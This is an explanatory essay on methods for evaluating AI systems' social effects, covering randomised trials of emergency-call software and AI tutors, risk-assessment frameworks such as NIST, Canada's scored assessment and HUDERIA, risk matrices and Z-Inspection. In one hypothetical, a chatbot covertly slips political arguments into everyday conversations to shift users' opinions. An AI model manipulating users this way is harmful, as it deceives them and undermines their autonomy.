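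- **Base system:** biased or stereotyped portrayals of groups; cultural values and sensitive material; worse performance for some people than for others; privacy; the money the system costs; its environmental costs; and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content.
- **People and society:** trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

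The lists overlap on purpose. Energy use, for instance, is a property of the base system, but its effects on a river or a power grid belong to the second list. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that tests without context can mislead. A test for stereotypes may flag a sentence saying that lactose intolerance is common in some population, even though it is true. They hold that no evaluation, even a good score in all twelve categories, can justify an application that violates people's rights.

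Both frameworks have influenced later work. Solaiman and colleagues revised their paper as a chapter for an Oxford University Press handbook. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) brings the three layers into research on why people disagree when they label data for language models. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), goes further and treats models, people and institutions as continually shaping one another. Johnson compared the answers of PaLM, an older Google model, with responses to the World Values Survey. The model's answers on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. Johnson therefore wants evaluators to report whose values a model's answers resemble, instead of a single score.

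Weidinger and colleagues had already allowed for feedback between the layers, so the change is partly one of emphasis. But treating everything in a system as shaping everything else makes it harder for an evaluator to say what caused a particular harm, because the most reliable way to establish a cause requires a clear distinction between the system and its effect.

### A randomised trial of emergency calls

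In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the system. The groups should then differ only by chance in other respects, so a large enough difference in outcomes is probably due to the system. In one informative trial in Copenhagen, software monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops beating, and the patient is unlikely to survive 15 minutes without chest compressions. The caller is always a bystander, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from a description and then explain how to do compressions. The software transcribed the conversation and estimated every second how likely an arrest was.

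The system did well on recordings. Its developers tested it on 108,607 past calls, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems* (Lewandowski, 2021) gives its sensitivity, the share of cardiac arrests it detected, as 84.1 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the dispatchers. Its specificity, the share of other calls it correctly left alone, was 97.3 percent, slightly below the dispatchers' 98.8 percent.

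Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested whether the software helped dispatchers with live calls. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software suspected an arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and afterwards excluded 4,588, mostly because a national registry showed that there had been no cardiac arrest. This left 654 calls:

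| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The P value for recognition was 0.15, so a difference at least this large would occur about 15 percent of the time if the alerts had no effect. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference, but the counts imply one from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large gain but only weak evidence against a small one.

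It was also too small to detect a small gain reliably. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. For 90.5 and 93.1 percent this is about 1,700 arrests per group, around five times as many as the trial had. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a 10-point difference, based on the gap between software and dispatchers in the recordings. But the dispatchers who saw no alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points.

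The dispatchers' rate was this high because the trial included only cardiac arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers tended to detect these too. Of all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls the software processed, it detected 85.0 percent and the dispatchers 77.5 percent. Comparing their separate detection rates overstates how much the software can help dispatchers, who already recognise most of the same patients.

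If the dispatchers who saw alerts had acted on every one, they would have recognised 22 more arrests and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner. Researchers have offered several explanations for why they didn't. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain*, suggest a lack of trust. About 82 percent of the alerts in the group that saw them were false, and the software didn't show which words had triggered an alert or how confident it was.

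Explanations might have helped the dispatchers tell good alerts from bad ones. But Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations didn't make people more likely to follow a program and made its mistakes harder to notice. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that no one has studied empirically why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts, so the suggested reasons remain plausible guesses.

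Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more training. They also note that the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts. If the dispatchers learned from the alerts to recognise cardiac arrests better, they would also have done better on the calls without alerts, and the trial would have understated the benefit.

The main result also leaves out the effect of false alarms, because the researchers excluded those calls and estimated their effect separately. Following every alert would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 percent. That may be reasonable for 54 more recognised arrests across both groups, but someone else may need one of those ambulances. Training dispatchers is a simpler alternative. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites a study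 in which teaching, simulated calls and feedback raised recognition from 89 to 95 percent. That study used different calls, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a city deciding whether to buy the software should probably consider training first.

### Three AI tutors

Most students who have an AI tutor are free to ignore it, as the Copenhagen dispatchers were with their software. In 2026, researchers reported three large trials of such tutors, with results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

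In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone built half of their maths lessons around Google's tutor for eight weeks. They set the goals, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, a tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, over two school years in Tennessee. Khanmigo was available on screen while pupils who had fallen behind practised maths, but they had to choose to ask it for help. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave undergraduates access to a tutor built into their courses.

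| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Comparison | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Course sections without the tutor |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in maths per school year | −0.37 SD in final grades |

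All three figures compare everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they used it. This preserves the benefit of randomising, since keen students aren't concentrated in one group. It also makes the result depend on how much people use the system. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of pupils reached the planned 12 hours. Dividing 0.26 SD by 0.69 gives about 0.38 SD, the same as Google's estimate for pupils who completed the 12 hours. This calculation assumes that pupils with fewer hours gained nothing, so the estimate may be too high.

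Pupils in Tennessee used the tutor much less. The typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Pupils gained about as much as earlier research suggests they would from practising on Khan Academy without AI. The programme changed the exercises as well as adding the tutor, so Oreopoulos and Low can't isolate the tutor's effect.

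Schools may not improve results simply by making students use the tutor more. In the trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), adults who encouraged young children to use an AI reading program increased its use by one to four minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low note that this didn't raise achievement. At the US university, students with access to the tutor took part much less (0.90 SD) in their course's online activities. Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI tutor may reduce engagement with existing ways of learning without improving results.

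Their estimate for grades is less secure than the one for participation. When they included all courses, the fall was 0.29 SD and no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. Grades can also depend on participation, not just knowledge. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, mostly from supervised written exams, when instructors designed how their students would use AI. This fits the idea that course design matters more than access to a tutor, but the trials differ in too many other ways, including age, subject and country, for the comparison to prove it.

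Whether an AI system looks helpful can depend on which outcome evaluators measure. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 75 students on a proofs course got AI support earlier than 78 others. While only the first group had access, its students scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

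An average can also hide differences in who benefits. In Sierra Leone, the tutor's effect was about 0.2 SD larger for each SD by which a pupil started ahead. This implies a gain of roughly 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above the average and 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below it. Google acknowledges that it wants larger gains for pupils who start behind. At the US university, the estimated losses were greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university. A school that cares about equality might reasonably reject a tutor that raises the average, or at least insist on changes first.

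### Effects that build up over time

A longitudinal study follows the same people over months or years. It can detect effects that a short experiment would miss, such as dependence on a system or a skill that fades. But people drop out, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. In a Tennessee program, pupils left remedial sessions once their scores were high enough. If the program worked, the pupils it helped would have left sooner, and comparing only those who remained would have made it look less effective than it was. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept following pupils after they left.

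The length and form of exposure can also change a result. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated exposure made content more persuasive, but only up to a point. Suppose one team gives people a chatbot that covertly argues against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic comes up, and opinion moves by 1 percentage point after eight weeks. Another team's chatbot argues openly in a single conversation, and opinion moves by 20 points.

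The 20-point figure is more relevant to a campaign's chatbot, and the 1-point figure to an assistant that slips political arguments into everyday conversations. Neither would measure how persuasive AI is in general. The comparison also wouldn't show that secrecy makes arguments weak, because a conversation devoted to persuasion differs from occasional remarks in more than its openness. Even a 1-point shift could matter in a close vote if the assistant talked to millions of people.

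### Pilots, interviews and incident reports

Organisations often begin with a field pilot, a limited period of real use, usually without a randomly chosen comparison group. Pilots are good at revealing practical failures. In Copenhagen, the servers were too small, and the software processed only 75 percent of the calls during the trial. It is much harder to tell from a pilot what a system caused, because other things change at the same time. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) makes this point about university teaching, where every instructor is in effect running an informal experiment with AI. Each instructor's choices depend on the course, the university and the instructor's own habits, so the results are hard to apply elsewhere.

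Surveys can estimate how common an experience is if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Interviews are better for finding out why something happened. Teachers in Sierra Leone told researchers that they had learned new ways to teach familiar topics from Gemini, and that some pupils struggled because they couldn't read well or weren't used to computers. Test scores alone wouldn't have revealed either. But people can misjudge how a system has affected them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised students' test scores but not their own ratings of what they knew, so surveying the students would not have shown the gain.

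Consultation, unlike an interview, lets the people affected influence what the organisation does. They can object to a system's purpose or name a harm that the designers hadn't thought of. Members of the participation council that Amsterdam consulted about Smart Check could do this. However, the people who attend may not be typical of those affected, and they can't know in advance how often a harm will occur.

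Incident reports record harm that has already happened. Weidinger and colleagues cite an AI-generated image that led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, after which the US stock market briefly dropped. Such a case proves that the harm is possible and can show how it came about. It doesn't show how often the harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar images had no effect or how many incidents went unreported. If reports double, the systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention.

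### Energy and water

Environmental effects seem easier to measure, since meters can record electricity and water. The carbon emissions from running a system are roughly

electricity used by the computers × overhead for cooling and the building × emissions per unit of electricity.

Suppose the computers use a million kilowatt-hours and the overhead adds 20 percent. The total is 480 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and 60 tonnes on one that emits 0.05 kilograms. Emissions from the same model can therefore vary greatly by location, so a figure for energy alone isn't enough to compare them.

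Location matters even more for water, because a litre taken for cooling does little harm where water is plentiful but may do a lot during a drought. Weidinger and colleagues treat energy use as an early indicator at the capability layer, and recommend local studies of the power grid, wildlife and nearby communities to measure the actual damage. Evaluators also have to decide what to count. Training a model uses energy once and each answer uses a little more, so the figure per answer depends on how many answers they divide the training energy by. If several models share a data centre, evaluators must also decide how to divide the cooling water among them.

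### Work, trust and democracy

Effects on a whole society are the hardest to attribute to AI, mainly because there is no unaffected group for comparison. A translator who never uses AI may still lose work to people who do, and someone who never opens a chatbot may read news written with one. Comparing users with non-users would miss these effects, and could even make harm to non-users look like a benefit to users.

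Some effects appear only across a group. If many writers use the same model, each may write better while their work as a whole becomes more alike. A trial that judged each text separately would show only the improvement. Other effects are tiny for each person, so detecting them takes very large trials. Using the formula from the Copenhagen trial, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point shift on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

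Slow effects are even harder to attribute to AI. If trust in the news changes over a decade, governments, newspapers and social media will have changed too. The AI systems will also have changed, and the one that caused the effect may no longer exist by the time researchers have measured it. Even the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone began with one version of Gemini and ended with another.

Researchers can estimate AI's effect by comparing places that adopt it at different times. Suppose office employment falls by 5 percent in a region where companies adopted AI early and by 3 percent in one where they adopted it late. The 2-point gap is called a difference-in-differences estimate. It is valid only if employment would have changed equally in both regions without AI's effect, which nobody can observe directly. The method also misses any effect that is the same in both regions. If companies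 everywhere stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, the resulting job losses would cancel out in the comparison.

The effects could still be large, though some declines that coincide with AI's spread may have other causes. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluators may not know a system's direct impact on society until people are using it widely, and suggest forecasts and studies of comparable technologies as a first indication. A government deciding whether to allow a system has to rely on such evidence, because a proper comparison would come years too late.

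## How are risks estimated, and who decides what is acceptable?

Organisations rely on risk assessments when they must decide about a system before they can measure its effects. An assessment requires both arithmetic and knowledge of the people affected. How much risk to accept is a moral and political choice, though a score can make it look like a calculation.

### From a planned use to a residual risk

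The imaginary benefits program flagged 20 of every 100 applications, and 12 of those 20 had nothing wrong with them. Suppose an office plans to use it on 10,000 applications a year.

The assessor begins by writing down what the program will do, to whom, and what happens after it flags someone. This matters even if the program only advises staff. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must assess any program that gives an officer a score to consider, and must treat it as a new system if they start using it on a different population.

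The next step is to list everyone who might be harmed. *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies* sorts people by how closely they are involved, from the organisation that starts an activity to distant people it may not know exist. Nature, society and the economy form a separate category. The method is good at identifying distant victims, such as villagers near a mine that supplies materials for a data centre. It fits benefit applicants less well, because they chose to apply but did not choose to be scored.

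The assessor then describes, step by step, how each harm could happen. For example, an applicant's earnings vary from month to month, which raises the score. An investigator then withholds the payment, and the household misses its rent.

Estimating the likelihood requires a number for each link in that chain. Of the 10,000 applications, 9,000 are correct, and the program flags 1,200 of those. Suppose investigators delay one payment in 10 by more than a month, and one delayed household in 20 falls behind on rent. Then

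1,200 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 6 households a year,

or 1 in 1,500 of the applicants with correct forms. The figure of 1,200 comes from testing, but the "one in 20" may be little better than a guess. If it were one in 5, the total would be 24, so the assessor should report a range.

Assessors also need to compare this estimate with the harm caused by the checks the program replaces. If the office used to check 2,000 applications at random, 1,800 of them would have been correct, and under the same assumptions nine households would have fallen into arrears. On these figures, the program does less harm of this kind.

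The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out an order of preference for protective measures: avoiding the harm, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position, and compensating them if nothing else works. The office could avoid the rent arrears by paying applicants while it investigates them, but this would create another risk, because those who had made a serious error would run up a debt.

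Someone with authority has to accept the risk that these measures leave, or stop the project. The office then has to keep checking whether its estimates hold, for instance by counting late payments. The Council of Europe recommends continuing these reviews until the system is retired.

### Four frameworks

Official frameworks cover roughly these steps but leave different people in charge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 for organisations to use voluntarily. Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a non-binding method called HUDERIA for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU's AI Act provides for a fundamental rights impact assessment by certain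 deployers (organisations that use a system).

| | What the assessor produces | Who decides how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | A ranking of risks, with a response to each | The organisation |
| Canada's assessment | A score that sets the department's duties | The government sets the score bands, and senior officials or ministers approve the riskier projects |
| HUDERIA | A rating of each possible impact and a plan for dealing with it | National authorities or the project team |
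| EU assessment | A written account of the use, the people affected, the risks and the safeguards | The deployer, which notifies a regulator |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility and setting policies, and "map" means establishing the context and the possible impacts. "Measure" means analysing and tracking the risks, with or without numbers, and "manage" means ranking them and acting on them. NIST wants organisations to stop developing a system whose risks are unacceptable, but it leaves them to decide how much risk to tolerate. A cautious hospital could therefore reject a product that a reckless one accepts, even if both follow the framework.

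The EU assessment, in Article 27 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services. It also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often it will run, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed. The deployer must also describe how people will oversee the system and how it will respond if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The article doesn't require a score or set a level of risk at which the deployer must stop. Giving the job to the deployer makes sense because it knows the local circumstances, which the developer may never see, although the deployer usually also wants to use the system.

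### How Canada turns answers into duties

In the current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, are worth up to 77 mitigation points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the project at Level I (up to 25 percent), II (26 to 50), III (51 to 75) or IV (76 and above).

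The level determines what the department has to do. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duties included these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
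| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Projects at Levels II to IV also need a review by outside experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and make senior staff more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

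Suppose a project has 90 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but one more takes it past the 80 percent mark for mitigation, which lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and moves it to Level II. Under the 2023 duties, that one point would remove the requirements that a human make the final decision and that the head of the department approve the system. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but the extra point could come from a safeguard that has nothing to do with who makes the decision.

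Another odd result of adding up points is that low scores for data and software can offset a grave effect on people. The questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income and whether the decision can be reversed, are worth 52 points, while those about data are worth 55. A project with the maximum for impact and zero in every other area would score 31 percent, or Level II, which the government defines as "moderate impact". Real projects would also score some points in other areas.

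Officials who don't know an answer have to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious when the question is about safeguards, but when it is about risk, it can make a project look safer than it is. The government reduces the problem by requiring a second assessment just before the system goes into use, when officials should know more.

Departments have to publish the results. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps manage a claims workload received 30 risk points and a Level I rating, so the department needed no expert review or public notice. That score isn't directly comparable with current ones because the government has changed the scoring over the years. Officials call the assessment tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

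The level also doesn't determine whether a project is good enough to go ahead. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people had looked for a bar they would need to meet, but nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca).

### How HUDERIA rates severity

HUDERIA divides severity into three parts. Scale is how serious the harm would be for someone who suffered it. Scope is how many people it would affect and for how long. Reversibility is how far those people could be restored to their earlier position. Assessors consider all three, along with probability, for each harm and each affected group, because a poor or elderly person may find it harder to recover from the same loss.

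This makes it harder to overlook a grave harm to a few people. One of the Council of Europe's examples is a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees, which tells survivors of domestic violence about shelters and their legal rights. It has few users, but someone could die if it sent them to the wrong address. At the other extreme is a digital identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people.

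The Council of Europe prescribes no formula for combining the parts. A formula can give very different harms the same score. Suppose a team scores scale, scope and reversibility from 1 to 5, with a higher score for harms that are harder to reverse. It gives the wrongful eviction of one family 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 4 for reversibility. It gives a two-week delay in every applicant's letter 2, 5 and 2. Multiplying the scores gives 20 in both cases. The result also has no clear meaning, because a harm that scores 4 need not be twice as bad as one that scores 2. The team might do better with a simple rule, such as a full assessment for any harm with a scale of 5.

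Under HUDERIA, teams also decide early on whether to build or use the system at all. Its "zero questions" cover whether an existing process would do the job better, whether the data are good enough, and whether there are enough staff and money to control the risks. Teams can return to these questions once they know what the safeguards would involve.

Because of this flexibility, two teams can follow the method and still rate the same system differently. An earlier confidential draft from the Council of Europe, published by the group Statewatch, also left the formula to each state. But the organisation's staff intended that draft as an annex to a treaty, and it required effective action on every potential adverse impact, while the final version is voluntary guidance.

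### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with a rating in each cell. In a simple example, both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk is rated high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium |
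| Risk B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |

An office that could deal with only one of these risks would choose B, although A's expected harm (likelihood times severity) is about 40 percent greater. The medium cells cause this problem. Expected harm is above 0.25 for every high risk and below 0.25 for every low risk, but for a medium risk it can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.5.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. Suppose severe harms are rarer than mild ones, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and the size of a risk is the product of the two. A risk with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 falls in the low category, although its product is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65 falls in the medium category with a product of only 0.065.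 Under this assumption, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so tossing a coin would identify the larger risk more often than the matrix does. Real harms don't follow this exact rule, but severe harms are often rarer.

A finer grid makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them. If the assessors have the two numbers, they can simply rank the risks by the product. If they have only rough impressions, as defenders of the matrix usually argue, they have a good reason to describe the risks in words, but sorting those impressions into coloured cells doesn't make them more reliable. One could also object to using the product because a catastrophe is worse than many small harms that add up to the same total, but that would make ranking A below B an even bigger mistake.

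### Do risk formulas leave people out?

A risk also depends on how people use the software, and Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that current formulas neglect this. They start from a standard definition of risk as a list of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and a set of consequences. In a targeted review of standards, textbooks and papers, they found no formula with an explicit term for how well the software, its operators and the organisation work together. They propose to add one, called socio-technical alignment (STA):

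risk = STA × the list of scenarios.

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means the parts work well together and reduce the risk, and a value above 1 means they amplify it.

Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. AI software predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then add two safeguards, one that monitors the AI and one that checks its input data. A conventional calculation would typically show a lower risk, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues point out that the risk could rise if the operators didn't understand the safeguards.

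Flehmig and colleagues are right about the danger, but the conventional calculation can include it. Suppose the software detects 95 percent of leaks and operators act on 90 percent of its warnings, so that they deal with 85.5 percent of leaks. If the safeguards raise detection to 98 percent but confuse the operators, so that they act on only 80 percent of warnings, the figure falls to 78.4 percent. Multiplying the two rates shows the deterioration, provided that somebody has studied how the operators respond. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can include such factors implicitly, but worry that assessors will neglect them because they are implicit.

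This worry seems justified, because an assessor who assumed that the Copenhagen dispatchers would follow every cardiac arrest alert would have badly overestimated the software's benefit.

Even so, a multiplier could make an assessment worse. An assessor who has already allowed for operators' mistakes in the likelihoods would count them twice. If the multiplication is taken literally, doubling a likelihood of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is impossible, though the paper uses the multiplication sign for a loosely defined "interaction". A single value of STA also can't represent training that makes one accident less likely and another more likely. Flehmig and colleagues haven't settled how to measure STA or weight its parts, and they say that their case study isn't enough to validate it, so for now it is more useful as a reminder to consider those parts than as a number in a calculation.

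### Measuring a society's capacity to withstand harm

The same AI system may do more damage in one country than in another. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things that affect the amount of damage. Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose a society to harm, such as reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond straight after a shock, for example with emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists.

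They tried the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. The exercise suggested practical improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices across government. It didn't produce an overall score, and they found it hard to say whether Australia was resilient enough because there was no agreed baseline for comparison. Some of the indicators are also only loosely related to what they are supposed to measure. For example, one proposed indicator of the supply of cybersecurity professionals is the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This is a doubtful measure because most programmers aren't security specialists.

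Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to adjust their safeguards and release decisions, which now depend heavily on tests of what a model can do. That would help if weaker preparedness led to stronger safeguards. It would be less welcome if a developer took more risk because a country had good hospitals, since the developer would be relying on protection the country pays for. A national score is also a poor guide to the risk of cyberattacks, because someone in a well-defended country can use a model to attack a badly defended one. Gandhi and colleagues want affected communities to help decide which risks the framework covers.

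### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

Two systems with the same expected harm can differ morally. The benefits program left six households in arrears, compared with nine under random checks. Suppose all its false flags fall on 2,000 applicants who filled in the form correctly but have irregular earnings. Their risk of arrears is then 6 in 2,000, or about 1 in 333, compared with 1 in 1,000 for everyone under random checks. The program therefore cuts total harm by a third but triples the risk to these applicants.

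Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, offer a way to examine such cases. They define an ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail in a responsibility towards someone else. This covers wrongs as well as harms. A reckless driver who hits nobody has done no harm but has still wronged the people on the road. Following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, they identify who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. When different people have these roles, the relationship between them can take several forms, which Douglas and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff:

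| Relationship | Who has which role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | One party decides; another benefits and bears the risk | A developer controls software that designs a surgical tool for a particular patient |
| Guarantor | One party decides and bears the risk; another benefits | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if work made with its AI tools infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | One party decides and benefits; another bears the risk | A developer profits from the surgical software, and the worker who prints the tool is exposed to a flawed design |
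| Adjudicatory | Three parties each have one role | A regulator decides whether a company may expose the public to a risk |

In all four, someone depends on another person's decision. Dependence becomes domination when the decision-maker has more power and no effective rules or procedures limit its use. Douglas and colleagues take the example of driverless taxis from the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm. Passengers choose to ride, and the developer is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers are also exposed to the cars' mistakes, but their only way to keep the cars off their roads is to campaign for a ban.

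Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, and if every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive. Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Most pedestrians benefit from ambulances and delivery vans, and many of them drive. It is less clear that people with irregular earnings benefit from a program that exposes them to three times the previous risk and everyone else to none. The office would have to show that they do, or spread the risk more fairly.

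Applying for a benefit isn't consent either, even if the form mentions the program, because someone who needs the money for rent can't easily refuse.

### Rights, thresholds and the case for numbers

Suppose the program saves the office €2 million a year and leads to 50 false accusations of fraud. A simple cost-benefit analysis would put a price on each accusation and accept the program if the total came to less than €2 million. Someone who puts rights first may object that no saving can justify accusing a person without a fair hearing. Teams using HUDERIA consider both whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the use is incompatible with human rights.

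The objection is more convincing as a claim about procedure than as a ban on ever wrongly suspecting anyone, because every method of investigating fraud, with or without software, will sometimes lead to an innocent person. Read this way, it requires the office to tell people what they are suspected of, listen to their answer and correct its mistakes, even if this uses up much of the saving. Cost-benefit analysis can then help to choose between programs that meet those conditions.

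Under the NIST framework and the EU assessment, the organisation that wants to use an AI system largely decides how much risk is acceptable. It may benefit from taking the risk, while others bear it. A legislature or an independent regulator would have less at stake but would also know less about the system. Consulting the people exposed would help, but they may disagree, and a majority who face no risk could outvote the few who do.

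The best argument for keeping numerical scores, despite their problems, is that an unquantified judgement is harder to challenge. If an official calls a risk "low", one reader may take this to mean 1 percent and another 20 percent, and neither can show that the official was wrong. The official may have made the same moral choices that go into a scoring formula, but others cannot see them. Critics can at least examine a formula's weights. For example, the published weights of Canada's assessment made it possible to work out the effect of a single mitigation point.

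This is a strong argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for combining them into a single score. An office could report the likelihood, scale, scope and reversibility of each harm separately, each with a range, and state who benefits and who is exposed. Applicants with irregular earnings could then dispute the assumption that only one in 20 households facing a delay misses its rent, perhaps using figures from a local debt advice charity.

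## How are the three kinds of evidence combined in one evaluation?

An evaluator who has error rates, interviews and a list of risks still has to reach a conclusion about the whole system, and few people can judge all of this evidence. A statistician may not know how a warning affects a patient, and a lawyer may not know whether an accuracy figure is good. Researchers have developed several procedures for bringing specialists from different fields together. One of the best documented is Z-Inspection, in which a team of experts examines a system and relates its findings to the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

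### Setting up a Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection began when a group of computer scientists tried to apply the EU guidelines to a real system. They could assess the software, but they knew too little about ethics and the field where people would use it, so they recruited experts in both. Vetter and colleagues divide the resulting process into three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve.

During set-up, the team and the system's owners establish who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, whether anyone important is missing, and what the assessors may publish. It makes sense to agree on publication early, because an owner who has just read an unfavourable report has a reason to keep it private.

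The team also looks for conflicts of interest. In one assessment, it excluded the product's original developers because the product was already on sale. When an outside company had built part of a system, the team excluded that company, and in some cases let only the system's owners communicate with it. These exclusions protect the team's judgment, but the team then depends on the owners for information that the builders know best.

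Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20 people. Their sample team of 15 has a leader, a note-taker, two owners of the system, three experts in the field, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one representative of the users. They also list representatives of the people affected as necessary, but the sample team has no separate place for them.

Finally, the team decides what the assessment will cover, which can determine the result. If assessors examined a program that explains medical risk scores but did not check the scores themselves, they might approve a clear explanation of a bad prediction.

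### From scenarios to tensions

The assess phase starts with a series of workshops on scenarios of use, where the system's owners describe what it is for, who will use it and what happens next, and the team asks questions. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control how the system's effects on people were described, even when they had little experience of its wider effects. The team therefore asks for precise claims and supporting evidence.

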